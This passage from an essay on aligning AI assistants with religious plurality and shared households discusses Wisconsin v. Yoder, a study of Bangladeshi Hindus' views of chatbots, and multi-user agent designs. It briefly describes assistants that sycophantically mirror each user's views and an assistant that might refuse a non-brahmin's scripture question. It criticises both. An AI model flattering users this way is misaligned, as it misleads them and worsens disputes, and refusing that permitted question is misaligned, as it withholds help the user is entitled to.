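Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the Court had considered only the parents and the state. He pointed out that a child who misses high school may lose the chance to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. One of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that high school was against her own religious views, so Douglas agreed with the ruling on her father. Nobody had asked the other two children, and he wanted the lower court to hear them before it decided their fathers'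 cases. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents and that nothing in the record showed that their children disagreed with them.

Douglas's approach is close to the proposal, since he would have let each child's own view count. Frieda, though, was fifteen and testifying in a case that would decide whether her father was guilty. Her testimony is some evidence of endorsement, but an assistant shouldn't treat it like the considered view of an adult with other options. Asking the children again later would help only partly, because leaving school early may limit the alternatives they can seriously consider at twenty. Still, the Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, and Justice Byron White noted in his concurring opinion that many children leave the faith when they come of age.

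In such a household, an assistant should give more weight to the child's age and the permanence of the decision than to how much the parents value renunciation. Parents can decide that a six-year-old will say grace and live without television, because she can change these things later. If a fifteen-year-old asks privately whether she could take high school courses from home, the assistant should tell her. This could cause a serious family quarrel, and parents who expect one may keep the assistant out of the house, which would leave the girl with less help.

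### What AI research has found about plural traditions

*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI systems treat disagreements within a religion. The researchers interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus, ten men and five women aged 25 to 63, from various castes and with varying knowledge of the scriptures. The interviews averaged about 40 minutes and covered the participants' religious ideas and their opinions of AI-generated answers, images and videos. The researchers then grouped the responses by theme.

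Participants found AI useful for looking up scripture and imagining deities, but several questioned which Hinduism it presented. One man said that chatbots favoured stories about gods with human forms and rarely gave the interpretation of Advaita, a school that denies any ultimate division between the self and the divine. He did not object to the devotional stories. For Das and colleagues, the problem is that a system can present one strand of Hinduism as the whole religion without disclosing this. Since Advaita has its own orders of renouncers, an assistant that does this could easily misunderstand a Hindu who had joined one.

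When another participant asked about caste, a chatbot said it depended on a person's qualities and duties. He called this a textbook answer that didn't match how people experience caste in Bangladesh. Others noticed that rewording the question could lead a system to assume that caste depends on birth. A woman who asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, got an answer about the god Rama, who is far better known.

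Casteist norms forbid one participant to touch certain scriptures because he is not a brahmin, a member of the priestly caste. He asks AI what they contain and calls this a "loophole", since he never physically touches the books. He seems to keep part of the norm and evade the rest. An assistant that took its account of Hindu norms from the strictest authorities might refuse to answer him. Under the proposal, the assistant would give the norm only as much weight in his case as he does.

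Das and colleagues recommend "interpretive alignment", in which a system flags contested questions, identifies the tradition behind its answer and offers other readings where appropriate. They also warn against systems that adapt to whatever the user assumes, for example by endorsing caste hierarchy for someone who already believes in it. Weighing traditions by each person's endorsement does not require this. Caste is mainly a norm about how people treat one another, so a man's belief in it does not justify an assistant helping him exclude his neighbour.

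The researchers did not intend the study's findings to generalise beyond the participants, and they collected people's impressions instead of systematically testing the models' output. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it happens.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a related concern about assistants that mirror users' views back to them when reasonable people disagree. In the shared house, such an assistant might tell the four that their rule protects something precious and tell the dissenter that the rule is oppressive. Everyone would feel supported, and the quarrel would probably get worse. The assistant would be more useful if it explained to each of them what the others care about, as far as the others allow it.

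Religious disagreement has received little attention in alignment research. *The religion problem in AI alignment*, an essay that appeared by September 2022, argues that researchers neglect religion because many of them are atheists. It estimates that over 80% of people are religious to some degree, and reasons that if alignment means aligning AI with human values, much of it must concern religious values. The essay also anticipates the difficulty with desire-denying traditions. If an AI asked a devout Buddhist about his preferences, he might reply that he wants help escaping the illusion that preferences matter. One reader worried instead that AI could align blindly with religious values and lock people into their present beliefs.

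The charge of neglect is fair for research on whose values an AI should serve. It applies less to research on finding out what a model is doing or getting it to follow instructions, because that work would be much the same whatever the model's users believed. The essay also groups people by large religions, for instance by describing India as 80% Hindu. A developer who responded by adding a single set of "Hindu values" would repeat the mistake that the participants in Bangladesh described.

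### What an assistant could do for a household or congregation

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) claims that no single system can align fairly with many stakeholders, and cites research on letting them set their own targets. In the shared house, each resident could have a private account with their own weights. Private accounts work for most of what an assistant does, such as ordering food, sending reminders and answering questions. They cost more to run, and the residents may come to share less of their lives. They also can't settle decisions that affect the whole house, such as whether to turn on the gas.

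The assistant should first look for a way to avoid that decision. For example, it could cook the dissenter's dinner at four in the afternoon and leave it in an insulated box. He would eat alone and his food would be worse, and the four would have to accept that someone in the house eats at night. These are small losses compared with him missing dinner or the four losing their fast.

If a common decision is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much each person's interests count. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a single assistant that serves several people. Somebody outside the system gives each person a level of authority and a priority weight. The assistant must not satisfy one person's request if it conflicts with a request from someone with more authority, and it may reveal private information only to people authorised under its policy. This suits a monastery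 whose monks have accepted an abbot. In a family, the same settings could let a father overrule his adult daughter. In a house where all six people have equal authority, the priority weights could bring back the problem of adding up the scores.

Taking turns would be fairer to the dissenter. If each resident decides for an equal share of the evenings, he can open the kitchen on five evenings in thirty, and the torn resident can do as she likes with her five. The four can go out on evenings when the kitchen is open. But he still misses dinner on at least 20 evenings a month because of a rule he rejects, and his housemates' fast is regularly interrupted, so some of them may no longer consider it a fast.

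The residents could also negotiate. *PEMAND* (2026) simulates household decisions with one AI agent for each member and an outside moderator. A real household could use a similar arrangement, which might help someone too shy to argue with her housemates in person. It would take longer than a vote, though, and whoever designed the moderator would influence the outcome. A simulation can't show that a real family would accept the result.

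The residents should write down whatever they decide, including how to change it and how much notice a new rule needs. The assistant can then enforce the rule against adults who accepted it. If the dissenter never accepted it, and no separate arrangement is possible, the assistant should open the kitchen unless the four would lose more, person by person, than he would. Written agreements favour the people who were there first. A newcomer who needs the room may sign a rule she dislikes, so the assistant should explain it to her before she moves in.

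Suppose a congregation of three hundred people who share a teacher uses an assistant to answer questions and send reminders about a fast. Members should be able to turn off the reminders without the teacher knowing. If someone asks whether she must fast while pregnant, the assistant can give the congregation's teaching, say whose teaching it is, and mention that other authorities differ. It should not pass her question on to the teacher unless she wants it to, even though he may then miss a chance to help her.

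Some congregations will want a chatbot that gives only their own teaching, as their leaflets already do. This is acceptable if the chatbot tells people whose teaching they are getting and they are free to ask another chatbot.
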